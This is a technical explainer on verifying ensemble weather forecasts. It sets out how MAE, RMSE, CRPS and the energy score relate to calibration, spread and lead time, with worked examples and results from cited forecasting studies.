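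Squared and absolute error reward slightly different kinds of blurring. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall in exactly one of five neighbouring valleys, each equally likely. The table gives the errors over the five valleys, averaged over many such days.

| Forecast | MAE (mm) | RMSE (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in one valley, chosen at random | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 mm in every valley | 3.2 | **4.0** |
| No rain anywhere | **2.0** | 4.5 |

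Spreading the rain thinly across the valleys minimises the expected squared error, while forecasting no rain at all minimises the expected absolute error, because each valley is more likely than not to stay dry. For a variable with a symmetric distribution, the same smooth field would minimise both.

A single model trained to minimise squared error learns to produce something close to the mean field, so it can rival a good ensemble's mean while giving no information about the range of outcomes. An ensemble made of 50 copies of its forecast would have the same mean and still give no information about the range. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) warns that an ensemble of identical blurry forecasts could have a good RMSE and yet miss extreme events. Such an ensemble may even have a lower mean member error than one whose members differ realistically, because each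 of those members incurs the double penalty. When Yang and colleagues trained a fast, one-step version of GenCast, they used the ensemble mean in the part of the training objective that compares the forecast with the actual weather, because pulling every member towards the same outcome might reduce the differences between members.

### The median of a vector

For a vector, the evaluator can take the median of each component separately or find one median for the whole vector. The spatial median, also called the geometric median, is the point with the smallest average distance to the members:

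$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x}\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|x_m-x\|.$$

*Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* (2012) calls the distance between the forecast's spatial median and the outcome the Euclidean error. In *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors*, Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2012) call the average of this error the bivariate MAE, since a wind vector has two components. With one component, this average is the ordinary MAE of the median.

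In one dimension, equally many members lie on either side of the median. In more dimensions, the unit vectors pointing from the spatial median to the members sum to zero, unless the median coincides with a member. There is no general formula for the spatial median. A common method starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the members, giving nearer members more weight. Baran and Möller (2015), in *Bivariate ensemble model output statistics approach for joint forecasting*, note that the spatial median is unique unless the whole distribution lies on a line. They also report the Euclidean error of the mean vector. The mean vector is the best forecast under this error only in special cases, such as a multivariate normal distribution, where it coincides with the spatial median.

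The spatial median depends on how the components are paired. In the earlier wind example, both ensembles have component medians of 3 m/s eastward and 4 m/s northward. The spatial median of the first ensemble is also (3, 4), but that of the re-paired ensemble is about (1.9, 4.4). If the axes are rotated, the spatial median still represents the same wind, whereas the component medians may represent a different one.

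Component medians can also combine into a forecast that is inconsistent with every member. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with 10 mm of rain in a different one of five valleys. The median in each valley is zero, so the component medians forecast a dry day even though every member has rain. The spatial median is 2 mm in every valley. The dry forecast has the lower MAE averaged over components, while the 2 mm forecast has the lower Euclidean error.

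### The single-forecast counterpart of the energy score

For a single forecast, the energy score is the distance from the outcome. With the area-weighted distance that Lang and colleagues use, this is the RMSE of the field, not its MAE. The two are equal in one dimension, but for a field the RMSE is larger unless the error has the same size everywhere.

The CRPS and the energy score use different distances, so they have different single-forecast counterparts: the MAE for the average CRPS, and the field's RMSE for the energy score. In the valley example, the five-member ensemble's average CRPS of 1.6 mm is comparable with the MAE column of the table, and its energy score of 2.5 mm with the RMSE column.

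Comparing one forecast's MAE with another's energy score can make the worse forecast look better. If a single forecast of global temperature has an MAE of 1.0 K and normally distributed errors of similar size everywhere, its RMSE, which here is also its energy score, is about 1.25 K. An ensemble with an energy score of 1.1 K is therefore better by that score, even though 1.1 K is larger than the single forecast's MAE.

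The order of averaging also affects the error. The energy score takes the root for each field and then averages over days, but some definitions of RMSE average over days first and then take the root. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) notes that its own formula averages over time inside the root and so differs from others in use. For the forecast that picks one valley at random, taking the root last gives 5.7 mm instead of 5.1 mm. The scores may also use different units. *Double-Diffusion* computes the CRPS in normalised units and the MAE in raw ones, and its MAE for traffic combines flow, occupancy and speed, so flow dominates.

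### Spread, tails and dependence

The MAE of the median depends on the members only through their median. Ensembles of 9, 10 and 11 °C and of 0, 10 and 20 °C therefore get the same MAE whatever temperature is observed. Raising the warmest member from 20 to 45 °C doesn't change the MAE either, so it doesn't penalize a false alarm in the tail or reward a justified warning.

Schuhen and colleagues give a real example of the MAE's insensitivity to spread. They corrected 48-hour wind forecasts from the eight-member University of Washington ensemble by fitting a two-dimensional normal distribution with adjusted means, variances and correlation. At Seattle-Tacoma Airport in 2008, the raw ensemble had no recognisable bias but was underdispersed. The correction reduced the energy score by 14 per cent, from 2.25 to 1.94 m/s, but the bivariate MAE by only 1 per cent, from 2.77 to 2.74 m/s.

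Shuffling the members independently at each place leaves every component median unchanged, so the MAE averaged over components is unaffected by the dependence between them. The Euclidean error of the spatial median can change, but does not always. When Schuhen and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to the whole Pacific Northwest, their method had a bivariate MAE of 2.80 m/s and a version with the correlation set to zero had 2.79 m/s, while the energy scores were 2.01 and 2.43 m/s. They attribute the poorer calibration of the zero-correlation version to the missing dependence, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap in energy score. Their fitted correlations never exceeded 0.35 in size, and for two normal distributions with equal variances, omitting a correlation of 0.35 raises the expected energy score by less than 1 per cent. The two versions probably differed in spread as well,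 which the bivariate MAE would not have detected either.

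## What do the two scores together show about calibration?

When two ensembles have the same MAE but different energy scores, the usual explanation is that the one with the lower energy score has a spread closer to its actual errors, since the MAE of the median ignores spread. But differences in sharpness, dependence or the number of members can produce the same pattern. Comparing the two terms of the energy score is a more direct check of calibration, because in a calibrated ensemble one term determines the other.

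### The calibration identity

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call a forecast auto-calibrated if the outcomes that follow a forecast distribution F themselves have the distribution F. On all the days when a forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, for example, the observed temperatures should have that distribution. The outcome Y is then just like another independent draw from F, so it can take the place of X′ in any average:

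$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|=\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|.$$

In words, the mean member error equals the mean distance between members. Substituting this into the energy score gives

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|.$$

The average energy score of a calibrated ensemble therefore equals its spread term. In the earlier wind example, the ensemble that matched the true distribution had a mean distance between members of 4.444 m/s and an average energy score of half that, 2.222 m/s.

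Resin and colleagues point out that a random sample from the true distribution is not auto-calibrated when used as the forecast. A ten-member ensemble, for example, puts all the probability on ten values. The identity still holds if the average distance is taken only over pairs of different members, because the outcome then behaves like an eleventh member. Including each member's zero distance to itself makes the average too small.

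With squared distances, the same argument leads to the familiar check that an ensemble's standard deviation should match the root-mean-square error of its mean.

Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, turn the identity into a statistical test. For each case they compute

$$D=\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|$$

and then test whether its average over all cases differs from zero. A positive average means that outcomes lie further from the members than the members lie from each other, so the forecaster is overconfident. A negative average means the forecaster is underconfident. Yang and colleagues use a ratio instead, dividing the mean distance between members by the mean member error. They interpret a ratio below one as a sign of underdispersion.

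### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the centre of a temperature ensemble misses the outcome by a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The members scatter normally around the centre with a standard deviation of s, and there are enough of them that ensemble size does not matter. The difference between a member and the outcome then has variance 1 + s², and the difference between two members has variance 2s². Since the average size of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, the CRPS is

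$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

| Spread s | Mean member error | Mean distance between members | CRPS | MAE of the median | CRPS/MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.764 |
| **1** | **1.128** | **1.128** | **0.564** | **0.798** | **0.707** |
| 1.5 | 1.438 | 1.693 | 0.592 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
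| 2 | 1.784 | 2.257 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

The MAE is the same in every row. The CRPS is lowest when the spread matches the error, which is also the only case where the mean member error equals the mean distance between members.

The ratio of CRPS to MAE is also lowest at the correct spread, where it is 1/√2, or 0.707. A higher ratio suggests that the spread is wrong but does not show whether it is too small or too large. For example, spreads of 0.5 °C and 1.66 °C both give a ratio of 0.764 and a CRPS of 0.610 °C, but the spread term is 0.282 °C for the narrow ensemble and 0.938 °C for the wide one. In this setting, a spread term smaller than the CRPS means too little spread, and a larger one means too much. An evaluator can find the spread term by subtracting the CRPS from the mean member error, but the MAE of the median is not enough.

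The CRPS changes very little with spread when the spread is close to its correct value. If the spread is 10 per cent too small, the CRPS rises by only about 0.3 per cent, but the mean member error exceeds the mean distance between members by nearly 6 per cent. Two ensembles can therefore have almost the same CRPS even though one is noticeably underdispersed. Comparing the mean member error with the mean distance between members is a more sensitive test for this than comparing CRPS values.

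The ratio of 0.707 also holds for vectors, with the energy score replacing the CRPS and the Euclidean error of the spatial median replacing the MAE. If the members' deviations from the median and the median's own error follow the same multivariate normal distribution, the difference between a member and the outcome is distributed like the median's error multiplied by √2. The mean distance between a member and the outcome is then √2 times the mean Euclidean error of the median, and the mean energy score is half that distance.

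A calibrated ensemble has a different ratio for other distributions. The ratio is 0.667 for a uniform distribution and 0.75 for a two-sided exponential one, which has heavier tails than the normal. For the calibrated ensemble in the earlier rainfall example, it is 0.6. A ratio of 0.75 could therefore indicate a wrong spread for temperature but a correct one for a variable with heavier tails. The identity does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

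### Why the identity is necessary but not sufficient

Every calibrated ensemble satisfies the identity, but some uncalibrated ensembles do too, because the identity compares only two averages. For the version with squared distances, *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) likewise calls agreement between spread and error a necessary but not sufficient condition for calibration.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a miscalibrated forecast can still satisfy the identity. Knüppel and colleagues found an example in forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates for 1965 to 2019, made with a model that assumed constant volatility. The model underestimated uncertainty before the mid-1980s and overestimated it during the calmer years that followed, but their test of the identity did not reject calibration at the 5 per cent level for any of five forecast horizons. A second test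 ranks the outcome's average distance from the members among the distances expected for a draw from the forecast, and checks whether all ranks are equally common. It rejected calibration at every horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2 per cent. In weather forecasting, an ensemble too narrow in winter and too wide in summer could likewise satisfy the identity over a full year.

Extra spread can also compensate for a bias. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, extend the normal case to an ensemble whose centre is wrong by b on average. With the other errors still having a standard deviation of 1, the mean member error becomes

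$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}\;e^{-b^2/(2+2s^2)}+b\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2+2s^2}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. For a bias of 1 °C, this equals the mean distance between members when the spread is about 1.43 °C. The ensemble then passes the check even though it is consistently too warm and, apart from the bias, too wide. Price and colleagues make a related point about their ratio of spread to error, which indicates underdispersion or overdispersion only if the bias is relatively small.

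Bias can mislead developers who tune an ensemble to minimise its CRPS. With a bias of 1 °C, the CRPS is 0.835 °C at a spread of 1 °C but falls to its minimum of 0.808 °C at a spread of about 1.48 °C. Tuning on raw forecasts therefore favours too much spread, and the ensemble is overdispersed once the bias is subtracted. Leutbecher and Haiden's newsletter article *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* recommends that ECMWF also use the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts when it develops its ensemble.

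The identity may also miss errors in the dependence between components. In a simulation by Knüppel and colleagues, the forecast is a normal distribution for ten variables, with standard deviations of 1 and correlations of 0.5. If the true standard deviations are 1.1, the test of the identity detects the error in 97 per cent of samples of 200 cases. If the standard deviations are correct but the true correlations are 0.4, the test rejects the forecast in only 8 per cent of samples, compared with 6 per cent when the forecast is correct, because the mean squared distance does not depend on the correlations and the mean distance changes only slightly with the correlations.

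Larger errors in dependence can break the identity in a way that looks like underdispersion. In the wind example, only the pairing of the re-paired ensemble is wrong, but its mean member error is 5.417 m/s and its mean distance between members is 4.612 m/s.

### Equal MAE, different energy scores

Schuhen and colleagues evaluated 48-hour wind forecasts for 2008, and their results across all 79 stations show how much the energy score can change while the MAE stays the same. One alternative to the raw eight-member ensemble was an error-dressed ensemble with 35 members. Each member is the raw ensemble's mean plus one of 35 recent errors in that mean, so the ensemble's spread comes from past forecast errors.

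Another alternative, ensemble copula coupling, kept eight members. It drew new values for the eastward and northward wind components from statistically corrected distributions, then paired them to match the rank order in the raw ensemble. For example, if a raw member had the second-lowest eastward wind and the third-highest northward wind, so did the corresponding new member.

| | Raw | Error-dressed | Copula coupling |
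|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Bivariate MAE (m/s) | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Energy score (m/s) | 2.47 | 2.19 | 2.33 |
| Energy score/MAE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Rank-histogram deviation | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row gives the total deviation of the rank histogram from equal frequencies. A rank histogram counts how often the outcome takes each rank among the ensemble members. A deviation of 0.53 means that about a quarter of the cases would have to move to other ranks to make the histogram flat. The raw ensemble's histogram was U-shaped, which Schuhen and colleagues interpret as underdispersion, or too little spread. From the ratio of 0.82 alone, we could suspect a problem but not tell whether the spread was too small or too large.

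Error dressing reduced the energy score by 11 per cent without changing the MAE. Some of this reduction comes from better calibration and some from the larger ensemble, since the usual estimator of the energy score gives worse scores to ensembles with fewer members. Copula coupling provides a rough control for size. With eight members, its energy score was 0.14 m/s lower than the raw ensemble's, half of the 0.28 m/s difference between the raw and dressed ensembles. The two corrections also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not separate the effects of size and calibration exactly.

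The corrected distributions behind the copula-coupled ensemble had a bivariate MAE of 2.79 m/s, clearly better than the raw ensemble's. Drawing only eight members from them made the median noisier and brought the MAE back up to 3.00 m/s, so the equal MAE does not prove that the forecasts had equally good centres.

Learned models can show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues compared their one-step version of GenCast with two existing methods for compressing such a model, using 25-member ensembles and 12 start dates in 2022. The existing methods had competitive ensemble-mean RMSE at short lead times, but their CRPS deteriorated faster, and their spread-to-error ratios indicated underdispersion.

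### When the two scores disagree

An ensemble with a more accurate centre can have a worse CRPS. For example, forecast A has a worse CRPS than forecast B if the errors of A's centre have a standard deviation of 0.95 °C and its spread is only 0.4 °C, while both values are 1 °C for B.

| | Error | Spread | MAE of the median | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.95 | 0.4 | **0.758** | 0.597 |
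| Forecast B | 1 | 1 | 0.798 | **0.564** |

A's MAE is 5 per cent better than B's, but its CRPS is nearly 6 per cent worse. A would score better on both with any spread between about 0.56 and 1.44 °C. With a spread of 0.95 °C, its CRPS would be 0.536 °C. B is better for someone who needs probabilities and has to use the forecasts as they are, but A is better for someone who can correct the spread.

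When the two scores disagree, the forecast with the lower energy score is not always better calibrated, as Baran and Möller (2014) show in *Joint probabilistic forecasting of wind speed and temperature using Bayesian model averaging*. They used two methods to correct 42-hour forecasts of wind speed and temperature for ten Hungarian cities from an 11-member ensemble. One method corrected each variable separately and then joined the two distributions with a Gaussian copula, which adds correlation without changing either variable's distribution. The other, Bayesian model averaging, placed a two-dimensional distribution around each member and took a weighted average of these distributions.

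The copula method had a lower energy score than the best-calibrated version of the averaging method (1.389 against 1.428). But its spatial median had a larger Euclidean error (2.029 against 1.998), and its rank histogram was further from flat (a deviation of 0.066 against 0.021), which indicates poorer calibration. Baran and Möller note that the copula forecasts were sharper and slightly biased, so their sharpness may have outweighed their poorer calibration in the energy score. Both methods were much better calibrated than the raw ensemble, whose rank-histogram deviation was above 0.3.

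### Sharpness and accuracy without a change in calibration

Two perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same MAE can have different energy scores. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C on the half of days that are settled and 1.5 °C on the half that are unsettled. One forecaster knows which kind of day to expect and uses the correct standard deviation for it. Another forecasts the same centre but can't tell the two kinds of day apart, so always issues an equal mixture of the two distributions.

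Both forecasts are calibrated and satisfy the identity, and both have an MAE of 0.798 °C. The first has a CRPS of 0.564 °C and the second 0.597 °C. The first has the lower CRPS only because its spread is narrower on settled days and wider on unsettled ones. Adjusting the second forecast's average spread would not remove this difference.

When both scores improve, comparing the sizes of the improvements can help identify the cause. If the errors and the spread shrink in the same proportion, so do the MAE and the energy score. Baran and Möller also corrected forecasts of wind speed and temperature from the University of Washington ensemble. The range of the eight raw members contained the observed wind speed in 45 per cent of cases and the observed temperature in 36 per cent, whereas the range of a calibrated eight-member ensemble would contain the observed value in 78 per cent. Bayesian model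 averaging reduced the Euclidean error by 4 per cent and the energy score by 18 per cent, so a better centre alone is unlikely to explain the lower energy score. Better spread and the switch from eight members to a full distribution probably contributed much of the rest.

A score can worsen for reasons other than spread. An upgrade to ECMWF's ensemble worsened the CRPS of five-day forecasts of tropical temperature at 250 hPa by several per cent. Using the normal approximation, Leutbecher and Haiden attributed 86 per cent of this change to bias, 14 per cent to larger random error in the ensemble mean, and less than 0.1 per cent to changes in spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 K, but this mattered because the random errors there were also small.

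Two ensembles with the same scores may still differ in calibration. One may be too narrow and the other too wide, like those with spreads of 0.5 and 1.66 °C. They may also differ in the dependence between variables. *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* compares two forecasts of five weather variables that have the same distribution for each variable but different correlations. After standardisation, both had a Euclidean error of 0.914, and their energy scores were 0.585 and 0.586.

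### Reading each combination

The table below compares a new forecast with a reference forecast, using the same cases and the same verifying truth for both. "Equal" means the difference is no larger than sampling noise. For vectors, "MAE" means the average Euclidean error of the spatial median. An MAE averaged over locations may also disagree with the energy score because the two weight large local errors differently.

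| MAE | Energy score | Likely explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The centre is more accurate, and any loss in the quality of the spread is small. | The new forecast has less bias, or more members. |
| Better | Equal | A worse spread cancels the gain from a more accurate centre. | The dependence is worse, or the new ensemble has fewer members. |
| Better | Worse | The centre is more accurate, but the spread is much too small. | The spread is much too large, the dependence is badly wrong, or the new ensemble has far fewer members. |
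| Equal | Better | The spread is closer to the actual errors. | Both forecasts are calibrated but the new one is sharper on predictable days; its dependence is better; or it has more members. |
| Equal | Equal | The forecasts are of similar quality. | One is too narrow and the other too wide, the energy score has barely registered a difference in dependence, or there are too few cases. |
| Equal | Worse | The spread is further from the actual errors. | The new forecast distinguishes less well between predictable and unpredictable days, has worse dependence, or has fewer members. |
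| Worse | Better | A better spread outweighs a less accurate centre. | The new forecast is sharper but no better calibrated, has better dependence, or has more members. |
| Worse | Equal | A better spread cancels the loss from a less accurate centre. | The dependence is better, or the new ensemble has more members. |
| Worse | Worse | The centre is less accurate, and the spread does not make up for it. | The new forecast has a larger bias, or fewer members, which make its median noisier and raise its energy score. |

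## How should the two scores be read as lead time grows?

Forecast errors grow with lead time until the forecast no longer depends on the state it started from, then level off at a value that depends on how variable the weather is and on the kind of forecast. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which introduces a learned model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, forecasts lose most of the information from their starting state by about two weeks.

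### Where the scores level off

Suppose the temperature at one place is normally distributed around its seasonal average, with a standard deviation of c. A climatological ensemble, whose members are past temperatures for the same time of year, is calibrated and has a CRPS of c/√π, or 0.564c. Its median is the seasonal average, which has an MAE of 0.798c.

A single realistic run does worse at very long lead times, because the weather it produces is still plausible but unrelated to the outcome. The difference between two unrelated temperatures has a standard deviation of √2c, so the run's MAE is 1.128c. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces this factor of √2, which also applies to the RMSE, to a 1974 paper by Leith.

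The energy score levels off in the same way. When global fields contain many independent weather systems, the area-weighted distance between two unrelated fields is always close to √2c. A climatological ensemble therefore has an energy score of about √2c − ½√2c, or 0.707c, while a single realistic run has a score of about 1.414c.

At shorter lead times, a share p of the variance is still predictable. The members of a perfect ensemble scatter around the predictable part with a standard deviation of c√(1 − p), and all the ensemble's errors shrink by the factor √(1 − p). The table gives the results in units of c. The damped run is the single run with its departure from the seasonal average multiplied by p to minimise its expected error.

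| Predictable share p | MAE, single run | MAE, damped run | MAE, ensemble median | CRPS, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.348 | 0.252 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.691 | 0.564 | 0.399 |
| 0.2 | 1.009 | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 1.128 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.564 |

Once less than half the variance is predictable, the single run has a larger MAE than the seasonal average. Damping the run towards that average removes this disadvantage without adding any information about the weather. When a fifth of the variance is predictable (p = 0.2), damping lowers the run's MAE by 22 per cent. A network trained to minimise squared or absolute error several days ahead similarly learns to smooth away features it cannot predict.

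This smoothing harms an ensemble. If the members have half the spread they should at p = 0.2, each member's MAE falls from 1.009c to 0.798c, but the median's MAE stays at 0.714c and the CRPS rises from 0.505c to 0.546c. If a model's single forecasts improve at long range but its ensemble scores do not, its forecasts have probably become smoother.

*VistaCast* (2026) reports that beyond two weeks, the errors of the single-forecast models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast soon exceed those of climatology. A single run of a perfect model would do the same, so this alone does not prove a fault, but an RMSE more than √2 times that of climatology would.

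### Plotting the curves

A useful plot shows four curves against lead time: the energy score, its spread term, the error of the ensemble median, and the ratio of the energy score to that error. Consider an ensemble for one variable whose spread is half its error on day 1 and about a quarter too large on day 14. With normal errors, and again in units of c, the curves would pass through these values:

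| Day | Error of the centre | Spread | MAE of the median | CRPS | Spread term | CRPS/MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.056 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.399 | 0.285 | 0.226 | 0.715 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.638 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.707 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.758 | 0.544 | 0.677 | 0.718 |

The MAE and CRPS both rise smoothly, so neither shows that the calibration has changed. The spread term starts below the CRPS, meets it on day 8 and is above it by day 14, which shows that the ensemble has gone from too little spread to too much. The ratio is above 0.707 at both the shortest and longest lead times. The spread on day 14 is also larger than c. A calibrated ensemble's average variance can't exceed that of the climate, so this is a warning even without outcomes to compare.

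Public archives often keep an ensemble's summary statistics but not its members. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) estimates the spread term from an archived standard deviation s as κs/√π, where κ is 1 for a normal distribution. In forecasts from the Sonny-ENS model, κ ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the variable and lead time. Assuming κ = 1 would therefore have overstated the spread term by 6 to 39 per cent, enough to make a calibrated ensemble look overdispersed.

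Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, plot the CRPS and the median's MAE from day 1 to day 15 for ECMWF's two 50-member ensembles, the physics-based IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS. They scored wind speed forecasts at 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. Both ensembles were strongly underdispersed on day 1, and less so as their spread grew. Both had a worse CRPS than a climatological forecast made from the latest 50 observations. At short lead times, their disadvantage was much smaller in MAE than in CRPS, as one would expect when much of the problem is too little spread. After day 10, the IFS ensemble's 96 per cent intervals were on average wider than those of climatology.

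This diagnosis does not apply to other variables. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that AIFS ENS forecasts of wind speed at 500 hPa were substantially overdispersed at short lead times in both hemispheres and the tropics.

The time of day can also affect the curves. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues, 2020) plots the errors of a global model's road temperature forecasts out to 168 hours. The errors spread out and a bias grew with lead time, but the errors also had a 12-hour ripple, because the model started only at midnight and noon and its errors tended to be largest in the early afternoon. Starting forecasts at more times of day, or plotting each time of day separately, distinguishes this cycle from the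 growth of uncertainty.

### Skill relative to seasonal climatology

Dividing by the score of climatology puts different variables and seasons on a common scale:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{S_{\text{forecast}}}{S_{\text{climatology}}}.$$

A skill of 1 is perfect and a skill of 0 is no better than climatology. The climatology should be specific to the season, and preferably to the hour. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C around its seasonal average and the seasonal cycle has a standard deviation of 7 °C, for a total of about 8 °C over the year. A forecast based only on the date would then have a skill of about 0.5 against a year-round climatology.

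For a calibrated ensemble with normal errors of constant size, the CRPS and the median's MAE give the same skill, 1 − √(1 − p). A gap between the two skill values is therefore another sign that the ensemble's spread is wrong. In the example above, the skill on day 14 is 5.0 per cent by MAE but 3.6 per cent by CRPS.

Differences in skill tend to shrink at long range even if one forecast remains clearly better. Adamov and colleagues also compared their perturbed-weight ensembles with AIFS ENS. At ten days, the CRPS skill of three of these ensembles was 0.089 to 0.131 lower than that of AIFS ENS. By day 15 the gaps were narrower, but only because every model's skill had moved closer to zero. The perturbed ensembles' skill was a smaller fraction of AIFS ENS's than at ten days, and one ensemble was slightly less skilful than climatology.

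Forecast skill can also disappear at different lead times under the CRPS and the energy score. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) evaluates a diffusion model's forecasts of sea surface height at coastal stations. The CRPS skill was significantly positive at all four lead times. The energy-score skill was positive at the shorter lead times but slightly, though not significantly, negative at 8 and 12 weeks. Positive skill at individual stations therefore does not guarantee skill for all of them jointly.

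### Why one average hides crossings

*PeakWeather* (Zambon, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2025) plots both the energy score and the median's MAE against lead time for hourly wind forecasts up to 24 hours ahead at Swiss weather stations. It compares several neural networks, trained on station measurements to minimise the energy score, with ICON, MeteoSwiss's 11-member physics-based ensemble.

The learned models' errors grew steadily with lead time, while ICON's stayed fairly flat. ICON had no great advantage in the first hours, probably because a grid cell represents a mountain station poorly. The best learned models were more accurate up to about 12 hours, and ICON was after that, especially for wind direction. The learned models did better against ICON on the energy score than on the MAE.

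The 24-hour averages don't show this crossing. One of the best learned models had a lower average MAE than ICON (0.999 m/s against 1.132), a lower energy score (1.125 against 1.407) and a lower direction error (37.2° against 39.1°). Someone who used these averages to choose a model for tomorrow evening would pick the learned model, although ICON is better at that lead time.

In the same study's temperature results, ICON and a learned model called DCRNN had nearly equal MAEs at the stations used for training, 1.481 and 1.488 °C, but their energy scores were 1.218 and 1.062 °C. For a single variable, the energy score is the CRPS. The ratio of score to MAE is 0.82 for ICON and 0.71 for DCRNN, which is almost exactly the value for a calibrated normal forecast. Zambon and colleagues' estimator corrects for ensemble size, so ICON's 11 members don't explain its higher ratio. A more likely explanation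 is that ICON's ensemble has too little spread for its errors at individual stations.

Pooling lead times can also hide a change in calibration. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis, 2025) compared six sets of temperature and wind-gust forecasts up to five days ahead. The paper's own method had the best energy score and CRPS with all lead times pooled, but it was underdispersed at the shorter ones.

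Averaging raw scores over lead times gives the most weight to the longest ones, where errors are largest. In one table of *DEF* (2025), a single forecast has a slightly lower RMSE than the best ensemble's mean at 60 hours (2.06 against 2.11) but a higher one at 234 hours (4.22 against 3.60). Averaged over the table's four lead times, the ensemble mean's RMSE is clearly lower.

### Expressing a gain in hours

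Users may find a gain in lead time easier to understand than a percentage. To calculate it, an evaluator takes the new forecast's score at some lead time and finds the earlier lead time at which the reference has the same score. In *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning* (2025), a neural network estimates the probability of a thunderstorm from each ensemble member. The average of these estimates was as skilful 11 hours ahead as a single member's estimate was 5 hours ahead, a gain of six hours. Kirkwood and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts have gained about one day of lead time per decade.

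The number of hours gained depends on how steeply the reference curve rises. Suppose the reference CRPS rises from 0.80 to 1.10 °C between days 2 and 3, but only from 2.20 to 2.22 °C between days 12 and 13. An improvement of 0.02 °C then equals a gain of about 1.6 hours in the first interval and a full day in the second. Near saturation, a difference well within sampling noise can therefore look like a gain of several days.

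The gain in lead time also depends on which score is used to measure it. A correction that only fixes the spread gains lead time on the energy score but not on the median's MAE. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) used the position error of tropical cyclones. On that measure, its learned ensemble, FGN, had an advantage of about 24 hours over GenCast between 3 and 5.5 days ahead. Part of this came from FGN's shorter time step, which made storms easier to track, but a version with GenCast's 12-hour step was still more accurate than GenCast beyond two days.

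### The lagged-ensemble benchmark

Brenowitz and colleagues wanted to know whether the low errors of learned single-forecast models would carry over to ensembles. Ensembles were hard to compare because each group perturbed its model differently, so the team used a method from the 1980s called the lagged ensemble. Its members are ordinary single forecasts that start at different times but predict conditions at the same moment.

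Each ensemble had nine members with start times 12 hours apart. For a nominal lead time of five days, the members' actual lead times ranged from three to seven days. Four of the nine members started after the nominal start time, so the method works only for past cases. But it has no settings to tune and applies to every model in the same way.

They applied it to Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast. They used forecasts started every 12 hours from January to October 2018 and verified them against ERA5. Complete ensembles existed for lead times of two to eight days, and this range also avoided most of the mismatch between ECMWF's starting states and ERA5.

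The two learned models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's model when scored as single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three models were almost tied on CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE when scored as ensembles. The small differences in ensemble-mean RMSE shrank with lead time, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential at many lead times. GraphCast's ensemble had less spread for a given error than the other two.

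Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that GraphCast's forecasts were blurred because it was trained to minimise squared error over forecasts of up to three days. To test this, they trained another network, SFNO, first on single six-hour steps and then on sequences of up to 11 steps. Longer sequences greatly reduced the RMSE of its single forecasts of 850 hPa temperature, but improved the CRPS and the ensemble mean much less, while the spread fell sharply. Since only the training length changed, this is good evidence that multi-step training caused the blurring. Spread also depends on other factors, since versions of SFNO with a finer internal grid had more spread, though they were not significantly more skilful.

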